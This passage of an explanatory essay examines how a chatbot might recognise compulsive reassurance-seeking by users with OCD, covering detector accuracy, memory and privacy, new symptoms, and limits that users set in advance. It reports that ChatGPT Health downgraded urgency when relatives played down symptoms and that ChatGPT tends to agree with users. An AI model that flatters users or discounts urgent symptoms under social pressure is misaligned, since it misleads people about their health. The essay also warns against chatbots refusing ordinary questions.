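The therapists' argument for declining to reassure applies only to people who ask compulsively, so a chatbot that follows it has to recognise them. Barkhuff cites a 2.3% lifetime prevalence of OCD in the United States. Suppose the chatbot looks for a sign that correctly flags 80% of people with OCD (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of people without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 users, first with one such sign and then with a second, equally good one.

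| | All users | Flagged by one sign | Flagged by both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have OCD | 2,300 | 1,840 | 1,472 |
| Don't have OCD | 97,700 | 9,770 | 977 |
| Share who have OCD | 2.3% | 16% | 60% |

When the detector relies on one sign, 16% of the people it flags have OCD. Requiring both signs raises that share to 60% but misses 36% of the people with OCD. The improvement also depends on the signs being independent, so that someone without OCD who shows one sign is no more likely than others without it to show the other. If the two signs always appeared together, the share would stay at 16%.

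Counting conversations instead of people gives a more realistic base rate. If people with OCD had, on average, ten times as many conversations as other people, they would account for 19% of conversations, and about 65% of the conversations flagged by a single sign would be theirs. The chatbot also only needs to judge whether a question repeats one it has already answered, which doesn't require diagnosing anyone.

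Four signs seem promising, but each also appears in people who don't ask compulsively:

- **Repetition** is the easiest to count. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots stop answering repeated questions or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. But people also repeat a question when the first answer was vague, so a chatbot that withholds plain answers will produce the behaviour it is looking for.
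- **Rewording** overlaps heavily with repetition, so the two are far from independent. The patient whom Armstrong describes kept revising messages and asking ChatGPT, "How about now?" Someone polishing a job application might do the same without being ill.
- **Brief relief** is probably the most telling sign. A user writes "thank you, that really helps" and is back with the same fear ten minutes later. Many people never mention their relief, though, so a chatbot would often miss it.
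- **The user's own statement** needs the least guesswork. Several people in Barkhuff's sample used the word "reassurance" for what they were doing. But Barkhuff also cites a report that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed, and people without OCD use the term loosely.

In the closest thing to a test of such a detector, GPT-5.4 sorted Reddit posts for Wang's thesis. But about half of those posts sought reassurance, a far higher share than in ordinary conversations, and nobody compared the labels with a clinical diagnosis.

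How accurate the detector has to be depends on what the chatbot does when the detector fires. If the chatbot asks "Has anything changed since my first answer?" and points back to that answer, a detector that is wrong 84% of the time does little damage. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the headache or suggests that the user has OCD, even 60% accuracy is too low.

### What memory adds and what it costs

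Within one conversation, a chatbot may have little information about the user. With memory across chats, it could detect that someone has asked about the same headache four nights in a row. It could also retrieve its first answer when the user opens a new chat, though not when they switch to another company's product.

People who tell a chatbot their fears leave a record of them. Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, that OpenAI can now train ChatGPT on chats that use a patient's connected health records, unless the patient switches this off. For some people with OCD, the record can itself become an obsession. One person in Barkhuff's sample had found it helpful to confess things to ChatGPT, then panicked on realising that the chats weren't private. They had already deleted the email address linked to the account and thought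 they could no longer erase anything.

To recognise a repeated question, a chatbot needs only the subject, the date and its own answer. It could keep these in a note that the user can read and delete and that expires after a few weeks. It doesn't need to store a full transcript or a guess that the user has a disorder.

### An anxious person with a new symptom

Such a guess could do harm when something has changed. Suppose a man who has asked about his headache on five nights writes on the sixth that his right hand has gone weak. The risk of a tumour for GP patients with a headache and weakness is 4.4%. His anxiety is a good reason to lower that estimate, because anxious people may report weakness more often when nothing is wrong. But even if they did so five times as often, his risk would still be about 0.9%, nine times the risk from the headache alone. Sudden weakness on one side can also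 mean a stroke, which is too urgent for the chatbot to first work out whether he is exaggerating.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give some reason to fear that a chatbot would discount his report. In cases where doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable, ChatGPT Health changed its advice 3.3% of the time when nobody had commented on the symptoms, and 13.3% when friends or family had played them down. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A stored note that "this user has health anxiety" might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

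So a record of repeated questions should affect only how the chatbot answers those questions. The chatbot should assess a new symptom as it would a new user's, even if the user has already reported 20 harmless ones. Some people will learn that reporting a new symptom gets them a new answer. The chatbot can limit this by suggesting one GP appointment to go through all the symptoms together, as long as none of them is urgent.

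### Limits that users set for themselves

Any user, not only a patient in treatment, could instruct a chatbot in advance. While calm, someone might choose a setting such as "If I ask about the same symptom more than twice in a day and nothing has changed, show me your first answer." Philosophers call this a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. It would remove most of the chatbot's guesswork, because the chatbot would follow the user's own decision and have to recognise only a repeated question. Some users would probably want this, since many of the people in Barkhuff's sample who used AI for reassurance asked others how to stop.

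The limit has to be on the number of questions. Armstrong's patient knew that ChatGPT tends to agree with people and told it not to "sugarcoat" its answers, but she kept asking for reassurance, including about whether the blunt answers were sincere.

A limit that the user can remove instantly won't hold for long, so changes could take effect only after 24 hours. The limit would have to lift immediately for warning signs and new symptoms, since the user may be right to worry this time. Many people with OCD have no diagnosis, so a company that offered the setting only to people who reported one would miss most of those it could help. It could instead offer everyone the setting the second time they repeat a health question, without mentioning a disorder.
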